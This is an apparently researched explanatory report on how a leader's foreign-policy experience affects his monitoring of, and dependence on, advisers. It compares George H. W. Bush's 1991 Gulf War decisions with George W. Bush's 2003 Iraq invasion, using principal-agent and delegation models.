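# Leaders' foreign-policy experience and their dependence on advisers in war decisions

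## What counts as experience, and why two wars against Iraq are compared

A president or prime minister deciding whether to go to war seldom has first-hand knowledge of the situation. Intelligence officers estimate the enemy's strength, generals write the plan, diplomats report what allies will tolerate, and a handful of senior officials turn all this into a few options. The leader makes the final decision. Advisers influence it by filtering information, framing the options and pressing for the policies they favour, according to the China and the World Program's summary of *The Role of Advisors* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Tyler Jost and three colleagues. How much influence they have may depend on how much the leader already knows.

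When voters worry that a candidate knows little about the world, American campaigns typically reply that he will have good people around him. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, who was advising George W. Bush on foreign policy, said of the presidency that "it's a whole team of people who are going to get things done." *Vive What Difference?* (2000), a sceptical Washington Post column that the Carnegie Endowment reprinted, quoted her. In 2016 Donald Trump suggested that he might not defend NATO's Baltic members. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, called this a "rookie mistake" and suggested that Trump's cabinet would think differently. In *Mitch McConnell thinks you don't need experience to be president* (2016), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders rejected that reassurance.

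Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that an experienced team cannot make up for an inexperienced leader, because the leader's own knowledge affects how well he can check advice, how far advisers believe the decision is theirs, and how wide a range of views he hears. People who are reassured when an inexperienced leader has experienced advisers assume that knowledge adds up across a group, so that it hardly matters who has it.

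### What experience is, and how far it carries

Saunders defines foreign-policy experience as substantive expertise in particular areas of foreign policy. People often, though not always, acquire it before they take office, through education, military service and earlier posts in government. General skill at running things does not count. A governor may bargain well with a legislature without knowing what it takes to occupy a city. Saunders thinks a leader needs exposure to security and defence to make decisions about war, and she speculates that a background in international economics would not be enough.

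She draws the line there because knowing a subject gives a person abilities that a talent for organisation does not. Somebody who knows a subject can break a large problem into parts, pick out which new information matters and connect it with earlier cases. In a briefing, such a person also has some idea of what should have been presented but wasn't.

The classic evidence that a clever leader could not carry expertise over from another field comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973) asked players to reconstruct chess positions from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players when the positions were meaningful, but no better when Chase and Simon placed the same number of pieces at random. The masters had ordinary memories in general and did better only when they could recognise structure they had met before.

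That result was slightly overstated. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples, with 903 participants in all, from chess, bridge, music, programming and other fields. Experts remembered even scrambled material better. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or about 0.29 after the researchers corrected for weak results that had probably gone unpublished. They attribute the advantage to a few small familiar patterns that survive the scrambling by chance, since experts know more of these patterns. So even the remaining advantage comes from knowledge of the expert's own field.

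Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, then asked whether training in one skill improves performance at something only loosely related. Music lessons seemed to raise children's cognitive and academic results by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with children who did nothing extra, but by only 0.03 standard deviations compared with children who did another activity. Saunders cites somewhat more relevant work by James Voss and Timothy Post on "ill-structured" problems, where experts may not even agree on what a solution would look like. Voss and Post concluded that general methods give poor answers unless the person applying them also knows the domain. It is therefore plausible that success in business or state government prepares a president badly for planning an occupation, though none of the chess and music studies included anyone like a president.

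Saunders acknowledges that experience also has drawbacks. She cites a review by Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, which reports that experienced decision-makers think more strategically but can also be overconfident. She also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts judge many political questions no more accurately than novices do. Her argument is compatible with Tetlock's finding because it requires only that experienced presidents be better at supervising knowledgeable advisers who may be wrong, not that they make better predictions themselves.

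Experience is practical to study because everybody can see it in advance. Advisers know on the first day what their president has done before and can behave accordingly. A scholar can classify a president as experienced without first looking at how he handled a crisis, which avoids circular reasoning. The measure is somewhat imprecise, since a list of posts is only a rough guide to what a person learned in them.

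### Leaders as principals, advisers as agents

Saunders borrows her framework from economics and the study of bureaucracy. A principal makes decisions and is responsible for them, while an agent informs the principal or acts on the principal's behalf. Here the leader is the principal and the adviser is the agent. Their relationship typically goes wrong in two ways. The first is hidden information, where the agent knows something about the world or his own aims that the principal does not. For example, a defence secretary might favour a small invasion force because he wants to remake the army, without the president realising it. The second is hidden action, where the principal cannot see how the agent does the work. A planning staff might skip the question of who will police the enemy's capital, and the president would see only the finished slides, presented with confidence. Careful selection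 of advisers helps against hidden information. The usual remedies for hidden action are monitoring and punishment, both of which burden the principal.

Most models of this kind assume that both the leader and the advisers are rational. Saunders relaxes that assumption. An overconfident adviser can give the president bad advice about war even if he is loyal and sincere. The president therefore has to manage his advisers' mistakes as well as their private aims. Saunders argues that how well he does this depends on the balance of experience, meaning how much he knows compared with his advisers.

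Saunders wants to explain the gap between how risky a chosen policy really is and how the leader assesses and deals with that risk. This is narrower than explaining whether a war ends well, which also depends on luck and on the enemy. This report uses "risk gap" to mean the difference between a policy's real risk and the risk the leader perceives. Saunders takes this distinction from Yaacov Vertzberger, who studied decisions to intervene abroad.

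Suppose, for example, that an invasion has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a collapse of public order, but the president puts the chance at 5 per cent. This misjudgment leaves a gap of 25 points between the true risk and the president's estimate. Suppose also that extra military police, if they arrive in time, would cut the true risk to 10 per cent. Sending them would narrow the gap to 5 points even if the president's estimate stayed the same. Keeping them at home would be a second failure, because the government could have reduced the risk. The misjudgment makes this second failure more likely, because a president who believes the risk is only 5 per cent has little reason to send the police.

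By contrast, a president who knows that the chance is 30 per cent and invades anyway has no risk gap, because he understands the risk and is willing to take it. Leaders who prefer to avoid war can also have a risk gap, since leaving a threat alone can be riskier than it looks.

The concept is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true risk of a war that happened once, and Vertzberger himself grants that no absolute measure exists. A war's result does not prove how large the gap was, so scholars have to judge the gap from what officials could have found out at the time and whether they tried.

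Saunders sorts the four combinations of experienced and inexperienced leaders and advisers by the kind of risk each brings. She calls the risk controlled when both the leader and the advisers are experienced. Her examples are George H. W. Bush and Dwight Eisenhower, who closely controlled his combative secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. An inexperienced leader with experienced advisers brings excess risk, because the advisers' biases can grow more easily. She places George W. Bush and Harry Truman in 1945 in this group. An experienced leader with less experienced advisers brings centralized risk, because the leader gains less from delegating and too much depends on one person. In her reading, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy fit this description. When neither the leader nor the advisers have experience, information-gathering is poor at every level, and she calls this incompetent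 risk. Her mild example is Jimmy Carter's early administration, since his party had been out of power for years and had few experienced people to offer.

All of these arrangements are dangerous, and their labels describe the kind of danger more than the amount. Because most presidents appoint experienced advisers, the practical contrast is usually between controlled and excess risk, which is the contrast she studies most closely.

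Older theories of group decisions identify other problems. Irving Janis blamed groupthink. Mintz and Wayne explain in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* that members of a close-knit group want uniformity more than dissent, so they overlook the limits of their preferred policy, overrate its chances and fail to consider alternatives. As a remedy, Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which advocates of different policies argue before the leader in a structured debate and none has a large advantage over the rest. The bureaucratic politics approach, which Graham Allison made famous with his study of the Cuban Missile Crisis, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials, who tend to defend the interests of their own departments.

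Saunders objects that all three leave out too much of the politics surrounding advisers, above all their unequal power. A president may have picked a famous adviser to reassure the public, and overruling him may then hurt the president politically. Those conditions make George's balanced debate hard to hold. Groupthink is also hard to apply to the 2003 war, because it depends on cohesion and the younger Bush's team was full of tension.

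### The two wars

In August 1990 Iraq, under its dictator Saddam Hussein, invaded neighbouring Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush assembled an international coalition to drive the Iraqi army out and obtained the UN Security Council's authorization to use force. The coalition began an air war in January 1991 and a ground war in late February. The ground campaign achieved Bush's aim in about four days, and he stopped the fighting on 28 February. Saddam stayed in power and crushed the uprisings that followed. Some critics later faulted Bush for leaving Saddam in power. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, replied that going further would have meant occupying Baghdad and ruling Iraq.

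For the next decade the United States contained Saddam with sanctions, no-fly zones and occasional air strikes. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush, the elder Bush's son, moved towards removing him, arguing chiefly that he had weapons of mass destruction. American-led forces invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad within three weeks. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons. The invaders had come with what planners called a light footprint, a small force with little provision for governing the country afterwards. Years of insurgency and sectarian killing followed. Bush sent reinforcements in 2007, known as the surge, and American troops left at the end of 2011. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, by Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, describes the invasion and occupation as "strategically costly and ill-planned",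 now a common verdict.

The two presidents came to office with very different preparation. The father had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. The son had been a businessman and governor of Texas. He knew little about foreign policy and was aware of it, according to *Trust but clarify*, an account of his first year by the Miller Center, a research institute on the presidency. He asked Rice, who had worked on his father's national security staff, to tutor him and to assemble a group of experts for the campaign. In December 2000, with the election result still in dispute, he told reporters that he valued her advice on national security "a lot", according to a transcript in The American Presidency Project's *(12/06) Bush Meets With Cheney, Rice* (2000).

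The group that he then took into government was full of people who had worked for his father.

| Official | Under George H. W. Bush | Under George W. Bush, up to the 2003 invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Dick Cheney | Secretary of defense | Vice president |
| Colin Powell | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer | Secretary of state |
| Condoleezza Rice | National security staff | National security adviser |
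| Paul Wolfowitz | Under secretary of defense | Deputy secretary of defense |
| Andrew Card | Deputy White House chief of staff | White House chief of staff |
| Brent Scowcroft | National security adviser | Outside the inner circle |
| Donald Rumsfeld | No senior post | Secretary of defense |

Rumsfeld was also experienced, having already run the Pentagon under Gerald Ford. In remarks published in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Bush later recalled the advisers he called together when a chance to strike at Saddam himself came up at the start of the war. They were Cheney, Powell, Rumsfeld, Rice, Card, CIA director George Tenet and General Richard Myers, the third chairman of the Joint Chiefs after Powell. Four of these seven appear in both columns of the table.

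To study the effect of a leader's experience, a researcher would ideally run one crisis twice with the same advisers and change only the president. The two wars against Iraq are about as close to that as real events are likely to come. Both presidents were Republicans from the same family, and they faced the same dictator in the same country. Neither team liked the idea of nation building (rebuilding another country's institutions after a war). Several of the most important advisers served both presidents. But the two men were near opposite ends of the range in their own experience, which is the factor that interests Saunders.

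The comparison is useful because some of the same senior people served in both governments. If how carefully a government weighs a war depended on its advisers' combined knowledge, the planners of 2003 should have done at least as well as those of 1991, since Cheney and Powell had already been through one war with Iraq. A shortage of experienced advisers therefore cannot explain why they did worse. Saunders concedes that the match is imperfect, because the attacks of 2001 came between the two wars, Iraq had decayed, and the first war influenced the second.

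Saunders wants to explain one part of the 2003 decision, which is why so experienced a team gave only a cursory look to the risks of invading with a light footprint. In principle, Bush could also have invaded with a large force and a plan to govern, or stayed out. But he had come into office disliking nation building, which largely ruled out the large force and left a choice between the light footprint and no war. Saunders thinks a more thorough look at the risks might have kept the administration from starting the war. The nearest equivalent in 1991 was the decision about when to stop and whether to go on to Baghdad, and she judges that the risk gap was smaller in that case.

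## How a leader's own knowledge checks what advisers say

Suppose a defence secretary brings an invasion plan to the Oval Office. He knows how many troops the commander first asked for, which assumptions the planners never tested, and how much of the plan's optimism is his own. The president knows none of this. He can ask only the questions that occur to him, and he has to recognise a poor answer. If he finds a weak spot, the secretary could lose that day's argument or even the president's confidence. A secretary who expects this will look for weak spots beforehand and either fix or admit them.

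In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders distinguishes two ways a president monitors advisers. He monitors them directly when he questions the plan and notices what is missing from it. He monitors them implicitly when they prepare more carefully because they expect a well-informed president to judge their work, which can happen even when he says nothing.

To monitor advisers directly, a leader needs both access to the facts and enough knowledge to evaluate them. Saunders compares the inexperienced president to a patient who still can't judge a doctor's choice of treatment after hearing it explained in detail. Such a president could likewise read every annex of a war plan and learn little about its quality. Openness is a common remedy for hidden action, but it helps only a leader who can understand what he sees.

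Implicit monitoring can work before the president has asked his advisers anything, because they know his record from the start. It also saves him time. No president can check a whole war plan line by line, but if his staff can't tell which lines he will check, they have a reason to get all of them right.

### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a successful war is worth +100 to the country, a failed one −100, and staying out 0. An adviser who wants the war knows that it has a 40 per cent chance of success. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the president should stay out. But the adviser tells him the chance is 70 per cent. If the president believes him, he calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40 and goes to war. His risk gap is 30 points, the difference between the real 60 per cent chance of failure and his estimate of 30 per cent.

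Whether the adviser exaggerates depends on what he stands to win and lose. Let approval of his plan be worth *b* to him, let exposure cost him *c*, and let *q* be the probability that the president exposes an exaggeration. If he reports honestly, the president turns the plan down and the adviser gets nothing. Exaggeration therefore pays if

(1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*, which is the same as *q* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

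With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, the threshold is 0.25. If the president would catch an exaggeration one time in ten, the adviser's expected payoff from exaggerating is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, so he exaggerates. If the president would catch it four times in ten, the expected payoff is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so he tells the truth.

The second president would miss six in ten exaggerations if his advisers tried them, but they tell him the truth anyway because exaggerating isn't worth the risk of being caught. This also makes implicit monitoring hard for historians to see, because a president who rarely catches his advisers exaggerating may have deterred them or may be failing to notice when they do it.

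In principle, a president who knows little could compensate with harsher penalties. If he catches only one exaggeration in ten, *c* must exceed 9 before an adviser does better by being honest. But a president who needs a famous adviser for political cover can hardly threaten him with severe penalties. If *c* is only 1 for that adviser, the threshold rises to 0.5. Harsh penalties also require the president to know whom to punish. He can't learn that from a lost war alone, because even a plan accurately described as having a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten.

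The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, the adviser could have exaggerated less. With these payoffs any figure above 50 per cent makes the war look worthwhile, so he could have said 55, and even a president who knows a great deal about war might not be able to tell 55 from 40. Experience should help more against gross distortions and against plans that leave out a whole subject. Second, an overconfident adviser may really believe his figure of 70 per cent, in which case fear of being exposed as an exaggerator won't deter him. Implicit monitoring can improve his advice only if the prospect of being questioned makes him recheck his own reasoning.

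### When expecting questions improves thinking

Psychologists have studied that effect as accountability, which means having to justify one's judgments to somebody else. Saunders relies on Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the research in 1999. They concluded that people are more likely to criticise their own reasoning in advance when they think their audience is "well informed (so that it cannot easily be tricked)" and powerful enough for its approval to matter. An experienced president fits that description well. An inexperienced one is just as powerful, but his advisers may think they can fool him, or that he won't notice an honest mistake.

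In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said it helps when people respect the audience they answer to, do not know what that audience thinks, and are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, had tested the last two conditions on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative-action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described this other person as liberal or conservative, or said nothing about the person's views. Some participants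 wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and some afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that some crimes deserve execution but worried about killing an innocent person scored 3.

| Audience the participants expected | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written afterwards |
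|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking clearly more complex only when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. People who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the average was 4.8 for anonymous participants who wrote their thoughts first, 5.5 for those expecting a liberal and 4.4 for those expecting a conservative. Once people had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on justifying it.

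The improvement was only about half a point, on a scale that measures how many sides of a question people considered, not whether they judged it correctly. The researchers also did not vary how much the audience, another participant, knew, so the experiment provides little evidence about the condition that matters most to Saunders. Tetlock and colleagues mention earlier work that is more relevant. It found that people who expected to pass on their views to someone with no independent knowledge became more prone to the common error of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking the pressures on them. They became less prone to it when they expected to justify their views to someone who might know as much as they did, or more. That fits Saunders's argument, but justifying a view and passing it on are different tasks, so the audience's knowledge may not account for the whole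 difference.

The finding about known views is a problem for her argument, because officials usually have a good idea of what their president thinks, and an adviser who knows it can avoid trouble by agreeing. Experience may make this worse, since a president with a long career has expressed more opinions that advisers can look up. Implicit monitoring should therefore work best when advisers know that the president understands the subject but can't yet tell what he wants to do. A president can help by keeping his preference to himself until he has heard the advice.

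A leader also has to question advisers early, before they defend a plan in public. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A cabinet member who has already defended an invasion plan in public is in a similar position, and may respond to hard questions only by building a better defence of the plan.

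Accountability fails in other ways too. People who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop making an effort, according to a passage from Tetlock's review that Beck quoted to him. A general might react this way if he thinks a president has no business asking about tactics, though he would probably think so less often if the president had run the CIA. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that people who expected to justify their predictions were more inclined to let irrelevant information dilute them. Similarly, advisers who prepare for every conceivable question could bury the important facts. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to stress what would be acceptable to those they answered to over what was most accurate.

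Much depends on what the adviser has to answer for. A government can judge intelligence analysts by their results or by their reasoning, as Tetlock and Mellers discuss in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging by results can be unfair because so much depends on luck. Some forecasts are also never tested. If an analyst predicts that an invasion would lead to disaster and the president calls it off, nobody learns whether the analyst was right. People can also manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, which hurt the company as a whole.

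Judging advice by its reasoning avoids some of these problems. American intelligence agencies have standards for reasoning, under which analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that such standards can turn into ritual, with analysts spending their energy on looking rigorous. A leader's own knowledge ought to be especially useful here, because a president who can follow the argument can object before the troops leave, instead of relying on how rigorous it looks or waiting for the result, which in a war comes too late.

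Checking what advisers say cannot produce information that nobody has. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts will make mistakes when the evidence is ambiguous, whatever pressure they are under. The pressure does affect which mistakes they make. A president who punishes missed threats much more severely than false alarms will get more false alarms, however well he understands the subject.

### What monitoring costs in trust

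Checking people's work can also offend them. Frey (1993) argues in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* that when principal and agent have a personal relationship, the agent can take monitoring as a sign of distrust and put in less effort. He expects the loss of goodwill to outweigh the gain in discipline in such relationships. In impersonal ones, such as those in a competitive market, he expects closer monitoring to increase effort, as economists usually assume. A president and his closest advisers, who may see each other every day, plainly have a personal relationship.

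Laboratory experiments support Frey up to a point. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld let principals decide whether to impose a minimum level of performance before agents chose how well to perform. Imposing a minimum signaled distrust and made agents less motivated, and most principals chose not to do it. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, most agents worked harder when the principal monitored them, but there was some evidence that effort fell once monitoring passed a certain threshold. A president can probably question advisers without discouraging them much, but checking everything they say is more likely to do so.

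Saunders argues that experience lets a leader avoid some of this loss of trust. A president who can't judge a war plan himself has to bring in somebody who can, such as an outside panel or a second department to redo the defence secretary's estimates, and the secretary will see that the president doubts him. A president who knows the subject can ask in ordinary conversation who will guard the ammunition depots, and the secretary may well take it as interest. Implicit monitoring damages trust even less, since the president does nothing that anyone could resent. This part of the argument is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared principals who knew the work with principals who didn't. An expert who picks over every detail can also be insulting, which limits the argument.

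### Monitoring before the two wars

Saunders finds little sign that George W. Bush probed the plans for postwar Iraq. She cites the journalist James Fallows, who interviewed people about those plans for several months and never heard anyone explain a step by saying the president had wanted it. Fallows partly blamed Bush's "lack of curiosity about significant details".

Two episodes she takes from George Packer's book *The Assassins' Gate* (2005) suggest that Bush also lacked the knowledge that curiosity requires. When he met a group of Iraqi exiles in January 2003, about two months before the invasion, the idea of an Iraqi opposition seemed new to him. He also seemed unfocused on the main questions about the occupation, which were what to do with the Iraqi army, how far to purge Saddam's Baath party, and what sort of interim government to set up. Packer also reports that Bush asked Rice,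 "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?"

Bush asked about the right subject, since somebody would have to look after the population once the regime fell. But he was asking for reassurance, and a plain "yes" would have answered him. A president who knew more about occupations would have asked which units would come, how many people they had, and when they would arrive. Advisers also learn about a president from questions like this. In the terms of the example above, an official who heard Bush's question would lower his estimate of *q*.

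These stories are second-hand, from a book published when the occupation was already going badly and people who had worked on the plans had reason to blame the president. Better questions might not have produced a better plan, because Rumsfeld controlled postwar planning. But Fallows and Packer describe the same habit, and Saunders cites no case in which Bush pressed his advisers hard on the occupation before the invasion.

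Powell's impression was that the elder Bush wanted "the details, all the details", as the journalist Bob Woodward put it. Saunders draws on Woodward's account of the National Security Council meeting after Iraq invaded Kuwait, where Bush quickly took charge from Scowcroft. He asked about diplomacy at the United Nations, where he had been ambassador, and about the likely reaction of China, where he had been envoy. His questions followed his career quite closely, as one would expect if a leader's experience determines what he thinks to ask.

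The best evidence of implicit monitoring comes from October 1990, when Bush asked for a briefing on how the United States might attack the Iraqi forces. Defense Secretary Cheney and Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first went over the plan at the Pentagon. They asked "question after question" and judged parts of it unwise. Cheney concluded that carrying out the plan with the forces then in place would be very risky.

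Cheney could have kept the plan at the Pentagon until it looked better, but according to Woodward, he thought he owed the president the briefing, weaknesses included. He thought Bush needed to know how far the deployment had got and to understand the costs and risks step by step, and he did not want to turn up months later with a finished plan and expect Bush to approve it. In a speech the month before, Cheney had said that the president belonged to the "Don't screw around" school of military strategy. Bush and Scowcroft heard the briefing the next day, three months before the air war began. They asked many questions of their own and came to much the same view as Cheney, that the military was not ready to attack.

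Both kinds of monitoring appear in this episode. Cheney and Powell examined the plan before the president saw it, and then he examined it too. It is harder to say how much of their care was due to him. A conscientious defence secretary might have done the same for any president, and Woodward's account of Cheney's reasoning flatters Cheney. The political scientist Steve Yetiv's study of decision-making in the Gulf War gives Saunders's interpretation some support. He found that Bush influenced his senior advisers' deputies even when he was not at the meetings.

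### When the leader intimidates, or knows less

A president who knows more than his advisers can make them afraid to disagree with him. The political scientist Stephen Wayne, whom Saunders quotes, thought the elder Bush knew more about foreign affairs than most of the people around him, except possibly Scowcroft. Although Bush reportedly listened well, Wayne suggested that his knowledge "may have worked to intimidate" people who fundamentally disagreed with him. Powell had doubts about going to war but found them hard to raise.

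To include this in the earlier example, let *d* be what an honest adviser loses by bringing unwelcome news to a president who wants the war and thinks less of people who argue against it. The adviser now does better by exaggerating if *q* < (*b* + *d*) / (*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the threshold doubles to 0.5, so a president who would catch four exaggerations in ten no longer hears the truth. If *d* rises to 3, so that honesty hurts the adviser as much as exposure, he does better by exaggerating unless the president is certain to catch it. Expertise therefore helps a leader only if advisers can bring him bad news without suffering much for it. A president as sure of himself as the elder Bush could lose part of the benefit of his expertise by discouraging bad news.

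Bush's knowledge was also uneven. Wayne observed that Bush deferred more to others and was more open to suggestions on military questions, where he lacked detailed knowledge. Bush may not have recognized this gap. According to Woodward, he assured his pollster in October 1990 that nobody understood the region better than he did, including its military affairs, diplomacy, economics and oil. A leader who overrates his knowledge of a subject may stop asking questions about it when he most needs to.

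Judging the attack plan at the October briefing required military knowledge, and Bush's career had taught him a good deal about China and the United Nations but much less about planning a ground offensive. Cheney and Powell had found the plan's faults before Bush saw it, and at the briefing Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, asked questions alongside him. Bush's own knowledge probably mattered less for finding the faults than for making Cheney and Powell expect to have to explain them.

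## How inexperience shifts decisions to advisers and limits what they find out

A president can learn what his advisers know by questioning them, but someone has to gather the information first. To estimate how many police an occupied city would need, a planning staff has to study earlier occupations and talk to people who know the place. This may take weeks that the staff would rather spend planning the invasion. An adviser who cares about policy will do this work more willingly if he expects his findings to lead to the policy he favours, but the president may use them to support a different one.

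Political scientists first analyzed this problem for legislatures. In *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, Hirsch and Shotts describe the standard model, which Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel published in 1987. A congressional committee can spend effort learning what a bill would do, but the rest of the chamber can then use that knowledge to pass a different bill. A committee that expects this may not make the effort. The chamber can encourage the committee to do so by agreeing in advance to vote on its bill without amending it, which is called a closed rule.

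In this invented example, a leader wants an outcome of 0 and his adviser wants 2. Each loses the square of the distance between the outcome and the one he wants. The outcome equals the policy plus a shock, which is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and only a study by the adviser can show which it is. Without a study, the leader's best policy is 0. The outcome is then 3 or −3, so the leader loses 9 and the adviser loses 1 or 25, an average of 13. The adviser's gain from a study depends on who sets the policy afterwards.

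| Who decides | Adviser's expected loss without a study | Adviser's loss with a study | Value of the study to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, using whatever the study shows | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| The adviser if he has done the study, otherwise the leader | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| The adviser in either case | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the adviser loses 11 in effort by doing the study, he will do it only if he then gets to make the decision. The leader should agree to this, because he would lose 4 from the adviser's favourite outcome and 9 from deciding without a study. But once the leader has the study, he can keep the decision, choose the policy that produces 0 and lose nothing. The adviser foresees this and doesn't do the study, so the leader loses 9.

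The leader therefore needs credible delegation, meaning that advisers believe he will leave the decision to them. A president has trouble making this promise believable because he keeps the legal power to decide, nobody can hold him to his word, and the better his advisers' work is, the more he gains by taking it over. He might build a reputation for not interfering, but a decision on war is important enough to tempt him to interfere anyway.

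### Information that lets the leader take over

Whether a leader can take over a decision from his advisers depends on how much he can learn from one recommendation. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, notes that earlier models treated expertise as a single piece of information, so a layperson could become an expert from one recommendation. He calls such expertise invertible.

Suppose the shock in the example is 3. The adviser wants an outcome of 2, so he recommends a policy of −1. The leader knows what the adviser wants, so he can work out that the shock must be 3, because −1 plus 3 makes 2. He then chooses −3 and gets his own favourite outcome of 0.

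Some real decisions are roughly like this, such as Hirsch and Shotts's example of Congress setting the defence budget during the Cold War without knowing how strong the Soviet Union was. Hawks wanted clear superiority and doves wanted parity. A dove who learned the true Soviet strength could work out the budget needed for parity, even if a hawk had collected the figures to justify a larger budget. A hawkish committee therefore had a reason to make the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

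Other decisions are harder to work out from a single recommendation. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) model them with Brownian motion, a jagged random path that gives the outcome of every possible policy. The adviser knows the whole path, but the leader knows only its general trend and how widely outcomes tend to stray from it. When he learns the outcome of one policy, he learns something about policies close to it and little about distant ones.

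Suppose again that the adviser recommends a policy that produces 2. On average, each step away from it brings the outcome 1 closer to what the leader wants, but each step also adds 5 to the variance. After *d* steps the leader's expected loss is

(2 − *d*)² + 5*d*.

He loses 4 if he accepts the recommendation, 6 if he moves one step, and 10 if he moves two, so he does best to accept. If the variance were 0, two steps would bring him to 0, as in the simple case. If it were 1 per step, he would move a step and a half and lose 1.75. In general, he accepts the recommendation when the distance between his aim and the adviser's is at most the variance per step divided by twice the average improvement per step. Here the distance is 2 and the limit is 5 / 2 = 2.5.

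The adviser gets the policy he would have chosen himself. The leader knows that the adviser is biased and that a better policy almost certainly exists, but he doesn't know which one it is, and a guess could turn out much worse. When an issue is this complex, the leader's promise not to overrule the adviser is believable, because he expects to gain nothing by overruling him. Callander concludes that leaders can delegate only sufficiently complex issues.

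The result requires that the leader dislike risk and that the adviser's aims not be too far from his. But Aybas and Callander find that an adviser with more distant aims can still get his way if there are few policies to choose from and the leader prefers the adviser's favourite outcome to the status quo. With so few options, the leader has to consider that the recommended policy may be the best available for both of them.

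### Inexperience in place of complexity

Saunders extends this idea in *No Substitute for Experience*. In the simple case, the leader could take over because he knew the recommendation, the adviser's aim, and the rule that the outcome equals the policy plus a shock. An inexperienced leader may not know the rule. He hears "−1" and suspects that it suits the adviser, but he can't tell whether moving to −3 would improve the outcome or ruin it. The information is then non-invertible for him, although an expert could invert it and the problem is not especially complex.

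For example, suppose a defence secretary who wants a small army recommends invading with 150,000 troops. A president who has studied occupations knows roughly how the number of troops affects public order, so he can allow for the secretary's preference and estimate how many more he would need. A president who hasn't studied them may know that the secretary prefers small armies but have no idea how many troops to ask for instead.

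Saunders builds on Callander's suggestion that later work could treat expertise as an ability rather than as a difference in knowledge. In Aybas and Callander's model, the leader usually lacks only practical knowledge of what each policy would produce. They briefly discuss a case similar to Saunders's, in which the leader also lacks theoretical knowledge, meaning the trend and the variance. They expect the adviser to keep control more easily in that case.

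Even an experienced president may know much less than his advisers about the enemy's forces at the start of a crisis, and he can't write his own war plan. Saunders compares his position to that of a legislative chamber under a closed rule. He can reject a poor plan but can't replace it with his own, so his advisers keep much of their influence, though they have to earn his approval.

Saunders persuasively explains why an inexperienced leader can't rewrite a plan, but it doesn't follow that he will approve it. He could refuse, ask somebody else, or overrule his advisers on a hunch, and advisers who expect him to act on hunches won't believe that the decision is theirs. In Callander's theory, the leader accepts the recommendation because he thinks the adviser's goals are fairly close to his own. Inexperience should therefore shift decisions to advisers mainly when the leader trusts their aims.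 George W. Bush probably trusted his advisers' aims, since he shared their dislike of nation building and had chosen them partly for it.

### Why freer advisers may find out less

Saunders predicts that advisers to an inexperienced president will gather less information, or gather it only about the options they have defined themselves. If advisers investigate more when they expect to decide, nearly the opposite should be true. Inexperienced presidents should have the best-informed advisers, because their advisers have the most reason to expect to decide. Saunders gives three reasons for her prediction.

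She argues that people who feel powerful judge risks badly. She cites research on financial decisions in which agents who felt more powerful, or more responsible for the decision, invested in riskier or more self-serving ways. Monitoring reduced the effect. These findings support her view that power without supervision is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that powerful people look for less information, because they concern the choices people make with the information they already have.

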